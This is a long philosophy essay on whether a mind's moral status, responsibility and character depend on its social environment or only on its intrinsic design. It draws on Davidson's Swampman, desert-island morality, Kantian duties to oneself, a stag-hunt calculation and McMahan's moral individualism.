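# Whether the moral status of a mind depends on its social environment as well as its design

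## What the question asks

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons to treat it in some ways and not in others. Many philosophers think this status comes from a being's own capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain or to reason, while others think it comes from the being's relationships with its parents, its community and the people who respond to what it does. Philosophers have similar disagreements about moral responsibility, which concerns deserved praise and blame, and about moral character, which is a mind's settled tendency to act well or badly. All these disagreements concern how much depends on a mind's design (its capacities, drives and ways of learning) and how much on its social environment (the other minds around it and their responses, practices and norms).

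Two imaginary women make the issue easier to think about. The first is thirty and grew up in a town with parents and schoolfriends. People scolded her when she lied and thanked her when she helped. The second is identical to her, molecule for molecule, but formed yesterday by a chemical accident on an empty island. She has the same brain, temper and scruples, and she seems to remember being scolded, though nobody ever scolded her. Nobody knows that she exists. Is there any moral difference between the two women?

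In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, reducing his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turning the tree into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman can't recognize anyone, because it has never met anyone, and that it means nothing by the word "house", because it never learned the word from dealings with houses. He doubted that it had any thoughts, but added in a note that an accidental or artificial origin doesn't permanently rule out thinking, since what Swampman needs is time to acquire a history.

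That argument is about meaning and thought, and it leaves open whether Swampman could be in pain. But if Davidson is right, the island twin's scruples are not yet about anything, so the two women are not duplicate minds in every sense. The comparison can avoid this problem by stipulating only that the twins share all their narrow psychological states, Hilary Putnam's term for states that do not presuppose the existence of anyone but the subject. Whether they also share beliefs is disputed, and anyone who sides with Davidson already has a difference between them that might matter morally.

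The town twin has a mother with special reasons to protect her and friends to whom she has made promises, but these obvious differences settle little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* separates such reasons from those that make up moral status. A parent has two reasons not to kill his child. One comes from being the parent and binds only him, and the other comes from the child's status and binds every moral agent. The wrongness of an act also does not directly measure the victim's status. Killing the town twin may be worse because it would devastate her family, but their grief is not a reason to spare her for her own sake. The question is therefore whether a sailor with no ties to either woman has as strong a reason not to hurt the one on the island as he has not to hurt the one in town.

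### Status, responsibility and character

Someone who says that the island twin lacks "moral status" might mean that hurting her is less wrong, that nobody could fairly blame her for anything, or just that she would probably behave badly. Only the first claim concerns moral status in the standard philosophical sense. The second concerns responsibility and the third concerns character. A mind can have moral status without being responsible for its actions or having good character, and it can be responsible without having good character.

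A being with moral status is a moral patient, whether or not it can act morally. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and respond to moral reasons. Tom Regan, the philosopher of animal rights, used "patient" more narrowly, for beings that matter but lack an agent's abilities. An anthology's *Introduction to Part One* reprints his definition, in which moral patients "cannot do what is right, nor can they do what is wrong". A baby is a patient in both senses. If she yanks her father's hair, she hurts him without wronging him, and he still has every reason not to hurt her back. She is not responsible for what she does and has no settled character yet.

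Some have disputed even this case. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (National Humanities Center, 2011), Regan summarizes his position and contrasts it with Kant's. Kant limited the equal right to respect to those who can apply impartial moral principles to their decisions, while Regan extends it to every "subject-of-a-life", roughly any creature whose life can go well or badly for it.

A chemical company that poisons a river may be responsible for the harm without having moral status. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* from the premises that corporations are conversable agents, meaning roughly agents that others can reason with, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. On his view, the company itself can be blamed. Yet few people think that dissolving the company would wrong it for its own sake, and poisoning a river is not a sign of good character.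 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a long dispute in which one side holds that only individual human beings can be morally responsible. People on that side can reject the example but still treat such a company as a conceptual possibility, which is enough to distinguish responsibility from moral status.

Good character is harder to separate from mattering for one's own sake and deserving praise or blame, and an example of good character without either has to be invented. Imagine a clockwork nurse that feels and understands nothing but reliably catches patients when they stumble. If character is only a settled tendency to act well or badly, the nurse has a good character, even though it doesn't matter for its own sake or deserve praise. Many people will answer that a mechanism like this doesn't really *act*, and so has no character. They may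 be right, but then they think character requires more than reliable good conduct, which raises the question of what else it requires. It is easier to find someone who has the other two without good character. A competent swindler matters for his own sake and deserves blame for his swindles, but his character is bad.

So the sailor may reach different verdicts about the same woman. He might hold that she matters exactly as much as her twin, that he can't blame her if she throws a stone at him, and that she will most likely share her water anyway.

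### Intrinsic and relational properties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) begins by contrasting mass, which a thing has purely because of the way it is, with weight, which it has because of how it interacts with the world. Mass is an intrinsic property, one that a thing has regardless of what else exists. The most important example of an intrinsic property for ethics is being in pain. A relational property, such as being someone's child, is one a thing has through its connection to something else. A thing can gain or lose a relational property without changing in itself. Xanthippe became a widow at the moment Socrates died, although his death did not in itself change anything in her.

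Strictly speaking, a property can be both relational and intrinsic. Having longer legs than arms, for example, is a relation, but only among one's own parts. Writers on value mostly ignore this complication, and it causes no problem here as long as "relational" means related to something outside the individual.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a test that applies to the twins. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings differ in their other properties. Vallentyne's *Intrinsic Properties Defined* describes an intrinsic property as one that depends only on what a thing is like at a given time, and not on any wholly distinct object or any other time. The past therefore counts as part of a thing's surroundings, and having had a childhood is relational, just as having a mother is.

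A capacity can seem to depend on the social environment when only exercising it does. If the town twin can play squash, so can the island twin, even though she has nobody on the island to play with.

Moral individualism is the view that only a being's intrinsic properties ground its moral status. It implies that the twins have the same status, since by stipulation they share every intrinsic property. Anyone who thinks the island twin matters less therefore has to reject individualism.

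Equal status would not prove individualism, because a relational theory might also imply it. Some philosophers hold that belonging to the human species confers status, and belonging to a species is a relational property. The island twin is human by her DNA but not by descent, since no human being gave birth to her. A species theorist could therefore classify her as human or not, depending on which biological criterion he chooses.

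### Causal and constitutive dependence

If a morally important feature of a mind depends on other minds, the dependence could be causal or constitutive. It is causal if other minds bring the feature about but something else could have done so instead. It is constitutive if the feature consists partly in a connection to other minds, so that nothing else could take their place.

An example that Davidson used for a different purpose illustrates the difference between causal and constitutive dependence. Two people have skin in exactly the same condition, but only one of them got it from the sun. Only that person is sunburned, and no inspection of the skin will reveal which person it is. The redness and soreness depend on the sun only causally, since a lamp could have produced them too. The sun also causes the sunburn, but being sunburned depends on the sun constitutively as well, because coming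 from the sun is part of what a sunburn is. For many purposes the difference doesn't matter, since the same ointment works on both people. For minds, the first question is whether a given moral feature depends on the social environment only causally, as the soreness depends on the sun, or constitutively, as the sunburn does. If the dependence is constitutive, the second question is why anyone should care about that feature and not merely about the mind's internal condition.

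Whether design could replace an environment depends on whether the environment only causes a trait or is part of what the trait consists in. If kindness depends on upbringing only causally, a designer who knew enough could build a kind mind directly. The island twin would be such a mind, since she has everything that upbringing gave her double without having been brought up. Whether anyone could do this in practice is a hard question, but nothing in the nature of kindness rules it out. If responsibility consists partly in having grown up among people who responded to one's conduct, however, no designer could build it in, because copying every trace the upbringing left would not give the mind that history.

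The remedy for a missing environment also depends on the feature. A rescue ship would immediately give the island twin any feature that consists in present relations, but a feature that consists in having a certain past would take time to acquire after the rescue, much as Davidson thought that Swampman needed time.

The duplicate twins can be used to test only for constitutive dependence, because by stipulation they share everything that an upbringing causes inside a mind. Testing a causal claim would require comparing two newborns of the same design, one growing up among people and the other alone. They would soon differ, and those differences would be the evidence. The answer would also depend on the alternative being considered, since "upbringing causes good character" may be true compared with total neglect but false compared with some well-made substitute for company.

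Philosophers have argued over both kinds of dependence in the case of personal autonomy, or governing one's own life. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) compares two theories. On John Christman's theory, a person is autonomous if she is competent to judge and choose and would not feel deeply alienated from her motives if she reflected on how she acquired them. Society matters only through its effects on her capacities and feelings, so the dependence is causal. Marina Oshana also requires that the person hold a social position from which she can actually manage the key parts of her life despite others who might coerce her. If the town twin came under a dictatorship overnight and her psychology stayed the same, she would lose her autonomy on Oshana's theory but not on Christman's.

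The choice matters in practice. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) argues that when people apply constitutive theories under oppressive conditions, the theories recommend actions that reinforce the oppression.

Baumann also doubts that the distinction fully holds once time is taken into account, because it compares a person with her surroundings at a single moment. Christman's theory counts as causal, yet it requires a person to reflect on the process that actually formed her motives. That process was a childhood for the town twin but a chemical accident for the island twin, who might well feel differently about her conscience if she learned of it. The theory could then treat the twins differently because of their pasts, even though it is officially about a person's inner life.

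### Four places for other minds

Other minds might be the source of moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views on which morality originates, at least partly, from rational agents binding one another. These views differ over what this binding requires. Contractualists derive morality from a hypothetical agreement among rational agents, which the island twin can be party to even while alone. Margaret Gilbert ties the authority to demand respect for one's rights to an actual joint commitment, which the island twin has never made.

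Relations might instead ground status. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is sufficient for the highest degree of moral status, while Bonnie Steinbock holds that it only enhances a status the being already has. Kittay's view does not require ranking the island twin lower for being nobody's child, because other conditions can also be sufficient, and accounts of this type usually include sophisticated mental capacities among them. Only a theory that made relationships *necessary* for status would exclude her. Moral individualists deny that relations ground status at all.

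Responsibility might require a history of living among others. Historical theories of responsibility hold that whether a person deserves blame depends partly on how she came to be as she is, and some of their defenders think upbringing matters especially. Opponents say blame depends only on her present make-up. The two camps argue over instant agents, imagined adults who, like the island twin, come into existence all at once with a full psychology and no past.

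Finally, other minds might shape a mind's character. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, under a good upbringing. The modern version of this claim is that minds learn to act well from social feedback, meaning others' responses to what they do. The opposing claim is that a better-designed mind could act well without it. A moral individualist can agree with Aristotle, because upbringing could be the main reason people turn out decent and still have no bearing on how much they matter.

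## The argument that morality lies partly in the world because other minds are in it

In one case, a woman sitting alone presses a button because she is bored, and the button is connected to nothing. In a second case, everything inside her is the same, but the button is wired to an electrode on a stranger in a soundproof room next door, and each press causes him agony. She does not know he is there. The argument from these two cases has four steps.

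1. The woman is in the same narrow psychological state in both cases, with the same evidence and the same motives.
2. Pressing the live button is wrong, and pressing the dead one is not.
3. If her mind alone settled whether her act was wrong, the two acts could not differ in wrongness.
4. So her mind alone does not settle it, and nobody could learn every moral fact about what she does by inspecting her mind.

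Pressing the button also stops being wrong if the live wire ends at a shop dummy. McGinn points out in *Ethics and Other Minds* that people have obligations to others as beings with minds, and that nobody is morally concerned about zombies, creatures that behave as we do but feel nothing. So pressing the live button is wrong because somebody is at the other end of the wire. The wrongness depends constitutively on that other mind, because only a being with a mind can suffer.

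The weak step is the claim that pressing the live button is wrong. Many philosophers think wrongness depends on what the agent had reason to believe, and the woman who pressed it had no reason to suspect anything. On their view, she caused a terrible accident but did nothing wrong. Adding a warning doesn't help the argument, because the woman with the dead button must then get the same warning, and she is just as reckless if she presses anyway. If the two women have the same evidence, either both act wrongly or neither does.

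The argument can still work despite this if it relies on other moral facts. A passer-by who knows about the wiring has a strong reason to grab her hand in one case and no such reason in the other. Once she learns what happened, she owes the stranger an apology and perhaps his medical bills. These facts depend on where the wire goes, whatever one thinks about "wrong", but the example doesn't show that blame does too.

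Disputes about disability have a similar structure. Calder (2008), in *Ethics and Social Ontology*, discusses the social model of disability, which holds that discrimination, exclusion and other features of the surroundings disable people, rather than physical impairment. A man in a wheelchair can enter a town hall that has a ramp but not one that has only steps. Examining his legs wouldn't reveal which town treats him unjustly. We can accept this without accepting the whole model, which has limits because accessible surroundings don't remove chronic pain.

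### The rule and its input

Someone who thinks morality is a matter of design has a good reply to this argument. A mind's design can fix a rule that leads from situations to acts, such as "don't press buttons that hurt people", and the world only supplies the situation. A mind with this rule will leave the harmful button alone if it can tell which one it is, and it needs no redesign when somebody moves the wire to another button. Similarly, the same rules of addition give two shopping baskets different totals because the baskets hold different goods.

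Two readers make versions of this argument in the comments under *Is Morality Given?*, a 2008 dialogue by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of his characters mocks the idea of an "external morality thingy", and a reader replies that it exists and consists of other people's brain states. Another reader describes morality as a function from facts about a community's preferences to norms of behavior. Different facts then give different norms, even if the function stays the same.

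The reply is right that a designer has nothing left to fix if he gives a mind the right rule and the mind reads its situation correctly. But this doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion, because an inspector who had read the woman's rule from her brain still wouldn't know whether she hurt anyone this afternoon.

The reply is also available whenever right conduct varies with circumstances, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Any such variation can be described as a single rule that takes the circumstances as input. For example, British drivers should keep left and French drivers should keep right, and the rule "keep to the side that others keep to" covers both. Even a cultural relativist could state their view this way, with "do what your culture approves of" as the rule, so accepting the division into rule and input doesn't commit anyone to much.

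People can still disagree about what makes a rule the right one, and whether anyone's actual practices or agreements help make it right. They can also disagree about what the right rule requires when the input contains no other minds. Philosophers have usually argued about the second question by imagining a desert island.

### Morality on a desert island

The philosopher Kurt Baier made morality social by definition. In his account from the 1950s, quoted in *Moral Point of View Theories* (Nielsen, 1999), to take the moral point of view is to regard a group's moral rules as designed to regulate the behavior of people who all count as equally important centers of needs and aims. *Moral Point of View* (Bloomfield, 2019) reproduces Baier's six conditions for moral rules. The rules must belong to the group's mores, have the support of characteristically moral pressure from the group, be learnable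 by everyone, be more than taboos, and come with principles for making exceptions and principles for applying them.

On this account, Robinson Crusoe has no morality before Friday arrives. He has no group and therefore no mores, and no competing human aims for a rule to regulate. If he drinks all the rum in a week, he is foolish but not immoral. Baier argued that societies need morality because everyone benefits when everyone accepts principles that overrule self-interest, but this doesn't apply to Crusoe, who has nobody to share the benefit with. In his later book *The Rational and the Moral Order*, Baier still treated morality as a social order, though one that permits people to correct its mores.

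J. L. Mackie and D. H. Monro, among other critics, complained that Baier had treated the morality of modern liberal societies as if it were morality in general. If equal concern for everyone is part of the definition, then Aristotle and the Icelanders of the sagas had no morality at all, rather than a mistaken one. Nielsen, who had defended a theory of this type thirty years earlier, thinks this at least looks like a reduction to absurdity. He suggests that defenders of such theories could claim to describe only liberal morality. But then Crusoe could lack a liberal morality and still have some other kind.

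W. D. Falk's essay "Morality, Self, and Others", reprinted in *Morality and Self-Interest* (Bloomfield 2008), opens with a dialogue on this question. A speaker called Out holds that a person has moral duties only on account of others, and finds it inconceivable that a man could have any on a desert island without people or animals. His opponent, In, eventually concedes the word "moral" but replies that even if everyone reserves it for duties that rest on the good of others, a duty that rests on one's own good may bind just as firmly. Similarly, a lay analyst isn't a doctor, because he has no medical degree, but he may still be able to cure people.

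Falk also explains why duties to others usually feel sterner. Someone who ought to save only because he wants a comfortable old age can often escape the duty by giving up the wish, but someone who ought to save because he ought to provide for his children still has the duty if he loses interest in them. Most people care about themselves without urging and need a good deal of it to care about others, so the sterner duties mostly concern others. Falk thinks this is only a fact about human psychology. If people cared about others spontaneously and had to learn to care about themselves, most of their stern duties would concern themselves.

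He also gives a more ordinary example, a woman who ought to break away from a demanding parent but shrinks from doing it. He thinks the commitment that comes before all others is to live without evading or deceiving oneself about what one has good reason to do. Its ground is personal, and Crusoe could fail to live up to it while alone on his island.

Some of this dispute is about words, because "morality" can express either of two concepts that William Frankena distinguished (1966). In the first sense, a morality is any guide to action that a person accepts as final and overriding. Bloomfield observes that Gandhi and Hitler both had moralities in this sense. In the second sense, the guide must also take account of effects on others. The island twin, who lives by her scruples, has a morality in the first sense even if no one else exists. She has one in the second sense only so far as her scruples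 concern other people, who might never appear.

The island in these examples also has to have no animals that can suffer and no people who might arrive later. Crusoe had a dog and two cats, and a castaway with only a turtle for company can still torture it. A castaway who fouls the only spring may kill the next castaway.

It is a substantive question, not a verbal one, whether anything binds a truly solitary being as firmly as duties to others bind the rest of us. Falk considers a view that he associates with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, on which obligations come only from social rules and from the claims people have on one another. On this view, there may be things a castaway ought to do, but he has no obligation to do them. Nobody on the island can call him to account, but if he wastes his life there, the absence of anyone to complain doesn't obviously make the waste all right.

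### Duties to oneself

Kant's duties to oneself are the main counterexample to the claim that morality is essentially social. They include duties not to kill oneself, not to drink oneself into a stupor and to develop one's abilities. Timmermann's *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended* (2006) defines them as duties that essentially involve the agent alone, and claims that morality makes no sense without them.

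That definition excludes many everyday examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* distinguishes duties owed to oneself from duties that merely concern oneself. Someone who promises a friend to stop wearing tacky hats has a duty that concerns himself, but he owes it to the friend. Crusoe's case can test the social view only if it involves a duty he owes to himself.

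In an 1814 letter that *The Fallacies of Egoism and Altruism* quotes, Thomas Jefferson wrote that "in strict language" we can owe no duties to ourselves. Marcus Singer later made this doubt precise with three premises. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against him. Whoever has a right can give it up and so release the person with the duty. And nobody can release himself from a duty. If both parties are the same person, the first two premises imply that he can release himself, which the third rules out. Kant had already seen the problem and answered that the self appears in the duty in two senses, as the free rational being that imposes it and as the natural being that has to comply.

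Most defenders of duties to oneself deny that every duty gives someone a right that he can waive. A creditor can cancel a debt, but they argue that nobody can cancel the duty to love his neighbors, because it depends on the neighbors mattering, and they can't stop mattering at will. The same is true of Crusoe, so he can't cancel his duties to himself. Critics reply that a duty without rights, waivers or enforcement is hard to tell apart from a mere value.

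Paul Schofield proposes that people owe duties to themselves at other times. A smoker's older self could fairly demand that he stop, and the young smoker can't waive the demand because he doesn't yet occupy the older man's point of view. But this seems to forbid too much, including plainly sensible choices such as taking a medicine that cures a severe illness now but has moderate side effects later.

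Others accept that people can release themselves from duties to themselves but deny that this makes those duties empty. G. A. Cohen argued that someone who makes a law that covers himself has to obey it until he repeals it. Schofield objects that a duty one can drop at will constrains nothing. Kanygina responds with the example of Linda, a diabetic who knows the risks but eats cake anyway, telling herself that a piece or two can't hurt. Careless consent doesn't always release another person from a duty, and Kanygina thinks careless self-release fails in the same way. Linda's guilt afterwards seems appropriate to Kanygina. The guilt is some evidence for a duty, although ordinary regret at her own stupidity would explain much of it.

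Schofield's proposal treats one life as if it contained two parties, which concedes something to Baier. The Kantian reply and Linda's case need no second party. If either succeeds, a mind could act wrongly in a world that contained no other mind, and morality would not be essentially social. The button argument would still stand, because its conclusion is only that *some* moral facts depend on other minds. McGinn makes the same exception when he says that someone who didn't believe in other minds could have no morality worthy of the name apart from duties to himself.

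### Minds that no argument moves

Yudkowsky's *Is Morality Given?* contains a different argument against the idea that morality lies outside the agent. In this dialogue, a character called Subhan argues that morality is preference, and one called Obert argues that it isn't. Yudkowsky warns that neither represents his own position. Subhan claims that for every possible mind that assigns something a value of plus one, there is an opposite possible mind that assigns it minus one. He says a mind is a physical device, and no argument can make it output 1 when its physics determines that it will output 0. So for every mind that a moral argument persuades, there is another possible mind that it would not persuade.

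His example is the Space Cannibals, who evolved to enjoy killing. They take oaths very seriously, and their society runs on promises and contracts for revenge. When one of them faces execution for a traffic offense, the others bid for the right to tear out his throat. No fact or argument would persuade them that murder is wrong. Obert insists they are mistaken, but when Subhan asks where the mistake is, Obert can only guess that they have a bad axiom.

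Suppose a Space Cannibal sits at the live button. When someone tells him about the stranger next door, he presses it again with more enthusiasm. This shows that the stranger's pain doesn't persuade him to stop. Concluding that his pressing isn't wrong requires the further premise that an act is wrong only if some argument could bring the agent to avoid it. Obert rejects that premise. He says that if a pill made him want to commit murder, his preferences would change, but murder would be just as wrong as before.

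Some philosophers do accept something like the premise. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman imagined visitors from outer space with no concern at all for human life. He thought it would be odd to say it was wrong of them to attack us, though we would fight them as enemies. If he is right, the cannibal can't support the button argument, because it isn't wrong for him to press either button. But the argument works without him, since for a woman who does care about strangers, whether pressing is wrong still depends on how the button is wired.

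One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether Subhan's argument proved too much, since there are also possible minds that do arithmetic and logic differently. Another reader answered that most of those minds would do badly and die out. The cannibals, with their reliable oaths, might do very well. The two cases do differ in what happens to minds that go wrong, but that doesn't show that the cannibals haven't gone wrong.

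Subhan's argument does raise a difficulty for the rule that pain counts against pressing the button, though not for the input, which is the stranger's pain. The stranger is in pain whatever anyone thinks about it, but his pain alone doesn't establish the rule. Subhan could accept the whole button argument and add that pain counts because human beings are built to mind it. Yudkowsky's own view, in the later essay *By Which It May Be Judged*, is that to judge the world is to compare it with a logical standard that isn't in the world, much as the product of two apples and three apples is six although no six lies on the table. On either view, other minds supply much of what the rule applies to, but the rule comes from elsewhere. Only someone who thinks that people's practices or agreements make the rule correct would find more of morality in the world.

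### A stag hunt

The stranger next door only suffers. Other people usually act too, and then what a person should do depends on what the others will do. The stag hunt, a game that goes back to a passage in Rousseau, shows how much this can matter.

Two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Suppose one hunter believes her partner will hunt stag with probability *p*. If she cares only about herself, she expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so she hunts stag when *p* is above 3/4.

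An impartial hunter counts her partner's food as much as her own. Suppose he hunts stag with probability *p*. If she hunts stag, they get a total of 8 when he hunts stag too and 3 when he hunts hare, so the expected total is 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p*. If she hunts hare, they get 3 when he hunts stag and 6 when he hunts hare too, so the expected total is 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*. Hunting stag does more good when 3 + 5*p* > 6 − 3*p*, or *p* > 3/8.

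| Chance that the partner hunts stag | Expected total if she hunts stag | Expected total if she hunts hare | Her own share from stag | Her own share from hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3 |

The impartial hunter should hunt hare in a distrustful village, where *p* is 0.2, and stag in a trusting one, where it is 0.8, though her values are the same in both. The selfish hunter makes the same two choices, so an observer in either village couldn't tell which hunter was selfish. They choose differently only when *p* lies between 3/8 and 3/4.

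A defender of design can fairly say that this is another rule with another input: choose whatever gives the higher expected total. But the hunter can't learn *p* from the rule. Suppose she is equally likely to be in either village and can't tell which. Her best policy is then always to hunt stag, for an average total of 5.5. If she knew the village, she could hunt hare in one and stag in the other, for an average of 6.2. Knowing her neighbors, whether from growing up with them or in some other way, therefore raises the average total by 0.7 per hunt, and extra benevolence can't replace that knowledge.

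Her choice may also change her neighbors. Falk thought the case for the social virtues weakens in hostile surroundings, but he also thought that dealing honestly with cheats could be a gamble worth taking, a matter of courage more than prudence. In the distrustful village, her hunting stag lowers the expected total by 1.4. If her example raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.8, the next hunt would bring in an expected 7.0 instead of 5.4, a gain of 1.6 that would more than make up for the loss. If it raised *p* only to 0.4, the best expected total would fall to 5.0, because more people would go after stags alone.

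The problem remains even if both hunters are well designed. Suppose both are perfectly impartial and each is sure the other will hunt hare. Each then does the most good by hunting hare, and they get 6 between them when they could have had 8. If each had been sure the other would hunt stag, both would have hunted stag. They might avoid the worse result by asking what they should do *together*, but each would need a reason to think the other was asking the same question.

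## The view that moral status rests on a mind's own properties

The woman who pressed the live button doesn't need to know much about the stranger next door to regret it. His pain seems to count regardless of whether he has a family or how long he has lived in the town. Moral individualists generalize from cases like his. If his pain counts because of what it is like for him, then an equal pain counts equally in anyone else, whoever their relatives are.

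James Rachels, the philosopher who named the view, used it mainly to argue about animals. He argued that if a human being's characteristics make it wrong to treat him in some way, then it is also wrong to treat an animal with the same characteristics that way. Jeff McMahan's *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005) defends a version in which some relationships give people moral reasons, but only a being's intrinsic properties give it moral status.

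This view explains how a whole society can be wrong about who matters. In the fairly recent past, most people with severe cognitive impairments lived neglected and out of sight in dismal institutions. McMahan argues that if a society's practices conferred moral status, those people would have mattered less then than they do now, which he finds plainly unacceptable. An individualist can say that they mattered just as much then.

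Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, quotes the philosopher Lori Gruen's warning that people have long used popularity, usefulness to others and similar relational properties to exclude outsiders. People have also used intrinsic properties, such as skin color, to do this, so the history of exclusion is a reason to distrust bad criteria of both kinds.

### What full moral status protects

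Philosophers who think that moral status comes in degrees call the highest degree full moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its core as a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Nobody may kill a being with this status to save another one, or even several. The pleasure someone would take in killing it is no reason to do so. The presumption may give way when a very large number of lives are at stake, but overriding it is still regrettable. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. For example, a father should consider fairness when he divides supper between his children, but a farmer needn't when he divides feed between his cows and his chickens.

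Full moral status is the highest status, so everyone who has it has it equally. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, describes one consequence, the equal wrongness thesis, which holds that wrongfully killing an innocent person is equally wrong whether the victim is young or old, cheerful or melancholy, clever or dull. The encyclopedia's version of his list also includes the victim's social circumstances. So if both twins have full moral status, the island twin's solitude doesn't make killing her less wrong.

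### Sentience, self-awareness, autonomy and care

Sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is the least demanding of the usual grounds for moral status. On some views, a being that isn't sentient has no interests, and therefore no moral status. Self-awareness is more demanding, because a being has to be aware of itself as a continuing subject of experiences. A dog might be in pain without being able to dread next week's pain as its own. Kant based moral status on autonomy, the capacity to set ends for oneself by reasoning. Agnieszka Jaworska bases it on the capacity to care about something, which she distinguishes from merely desiring it. A man may crave a cigarette without caring about cigarettes the way he cares about his daughter. Jaworska thinks the capacity to care is enough for full moral status, though perhaps not necessary.

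Some Kantians explain why rational capacities make a being matter by arguing that anyone who rationally chooses something must presuppose the value of her own such capacities, and therefore of the same capacities in others. Contractualists instead appeal to a hypothetical agreement, which a being can join if it can demand respect and promise it in return. On their view the capacity may be intrinsic, but it matters because of what it lets a being do with others. Both explanations have critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the literature offers no explanation for most other proposed grounds of moral status.

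The island twin seems to qualify on all of these grounds. She can feel pain, plan a raft and care about the mother she seems to remember. She has never met this woman, but only the capacity to care counts. If Davidson was right to doubt that a newly formed replica has thoughts, however, she can't yet plan or value anything. Autonomy would then be a relational property, because it would depend partly on a mind's past dealings with the world. An individualist who grounds full moral status in autonomy therefore has to reject Davidson's view, or at least show that the thinking autonomy requires doesn't depend on history. Grounding moral status in sentience avoids this problem if a mind can feel pain without any such history.

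Company might also affect a mind's moral status by letting it use its capacities. On most accounts of full moral status, anyone above a threshold has the same status, however well or often she reasons. Richard Arneson doubts that a threshold can be defended. If the capacity to set ends is so important, he asks, why shouldn't it matter that one being can set many ends and another only a few? He also thinks that a being who exercises the capacity has a higher status than one who has it but never uses it. The island twin can reason alone, but she needs someone else to bargain with or keep a promise to. If capacities such as bargaining and promising counted, she might have a lower status until somebody found her. Arneson's approach also implies that more intelligent people would have a stronger right not to be killed, which few people will accept.

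### McMahan's argument from impartiality

Individualists need to show that relationships *can't* ground moral status, since examples like the stranger in pain show only that intrinsic properties sometimes do. McMahan's argument relies on the difference between two reasons a parent has not to kill his child. Everyone shares the first reason, which philosophers call agent-neutral. Only the parent has the second, which they call agent-relative.

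1. A being's moral status gives every moral agent a reason to treat it in certain ways.
2. A special relationship gives reasons only to those who are in it.
3. So a special relationship cannot ground moral status.

Suppose that all human beings owe one another special concern as fellow humans, and that a Martian with a conscience lands on Earth. He must respect a typical adult because of her intrinsic capacities, but since he isn't human, shared humanity gives him no reason to treat a person with a severe cognitive impairment better than an animal with a similar mind. McMahan says the Martian's only extra reason would be indirect, like the reason to be careful with other people's pets. Anyone who thinks he should treat the person with the impairment better for her own sake has to find a reason that doesn't depend on being human. The sailor has no ties to either twin, so he is in the Martian's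 position with both.

Bell (2023), in *Against Moral Individualism*, argues that neither of the two main ways of distinguishing agent-neutral from agent-relative reasons prevents morally important relational properties from giving everyone a reason, and concludes that moral individualism is false. The distinction is hard to pin down, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists three main ways of drawing it, some of them incompatible. One common idea is that a reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person who has it, as "She is *my* daughter" does. Being an orphan is also a relational property, but anyone who meets an orphan may have a reason to look after her, and "She is an orphan" states that reason without referring back to the person who has it.

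Individualists must accept that some relational properties give everyone a reason to act, but their view allows this. If a man falls into a river, being in deep water is a relational property that gives everyone on the bank a reason to pull him out, but nobody thinks he mattered less before he fell in. His moral status stayed the same, and being in the river changed what that status required of people. A relational property is therefore a counterexample to individualism only if the reason it gives everyone is part of the being's moral status.

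Delon argues that some reasons of this kind are part of moral status. He treats moral status as the set of obligations that agents have directly to a being, and he thinks some of these rest on the being's vulnerability. Vulnerability, unlike a vase's fragility, isn't intrinsic. A perfect copy of the vase would break just as easily, but a perfect copy of a vulnerable animal could live somewhere safer. Many farm and laboratory animals depend on people because people bred them that way. Delon argues that everyone has a reason to protect these animals and owes the protection to the animals themselves. If this is right, the twins may differ in status, but in the island twin's favor. She has no doctor or neighbors, so the sailor may owe her more protection than her double.

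Delon also appeals to reasonable partiality, the justified priority that people give to those close to them. He has special obligations to his cat, and he wrongs her if he neglects her. Their relationship also gives everyone outside it a reason to prevent such neglect, or at least to blame him for it, and a reason not to obstruct him when he looks after her properly. The town twin benefits in the same way, because the sailor shouldn't stop her mother from caring for her.

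An individualist can answer by distinguishing a rule from the circumstances it applies to. The twins' circumstances differ, but both have the same claim that others protect them when they are in danger and let any relatives they have care for them. Delon would count the resulting obligations as status, while McMahan would count only the underlying claim. Both could still give the sailor the same instructions, so much of this disagreement is about what to call "status". A deeper disagreement would be about whether the same harm, with the same effects on the victim, could count for less because of whom she knows. Vulnerability and reasonable partiality give that idea little support.

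### Superchimps

Another rival to individualism holds that a being's moral status depends on its kind. On this view, a being has full moral status if typical members of its species have sophisticated minds, whatever its own mind is like.

McMahan argues against basing moral status on what is normal for a species by imagining Superchimps, chimpanzees with greatly enhanced minds. If they multiplied until they outnumbered ordinary chimpanzees, sophisticated thought would become normal for the species. On the view he opposes, every ordinary chimpanzee would then gain a higher moral status, even one in a remote forest who had not changed and had never met a Superchimp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case in which the Superchimps become a separate species. A Superchimp whose impairment left it with exactly the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee would then have a much higher status than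 the ordinary chimpanzee, though they would differ only in how a biologist would classify them.

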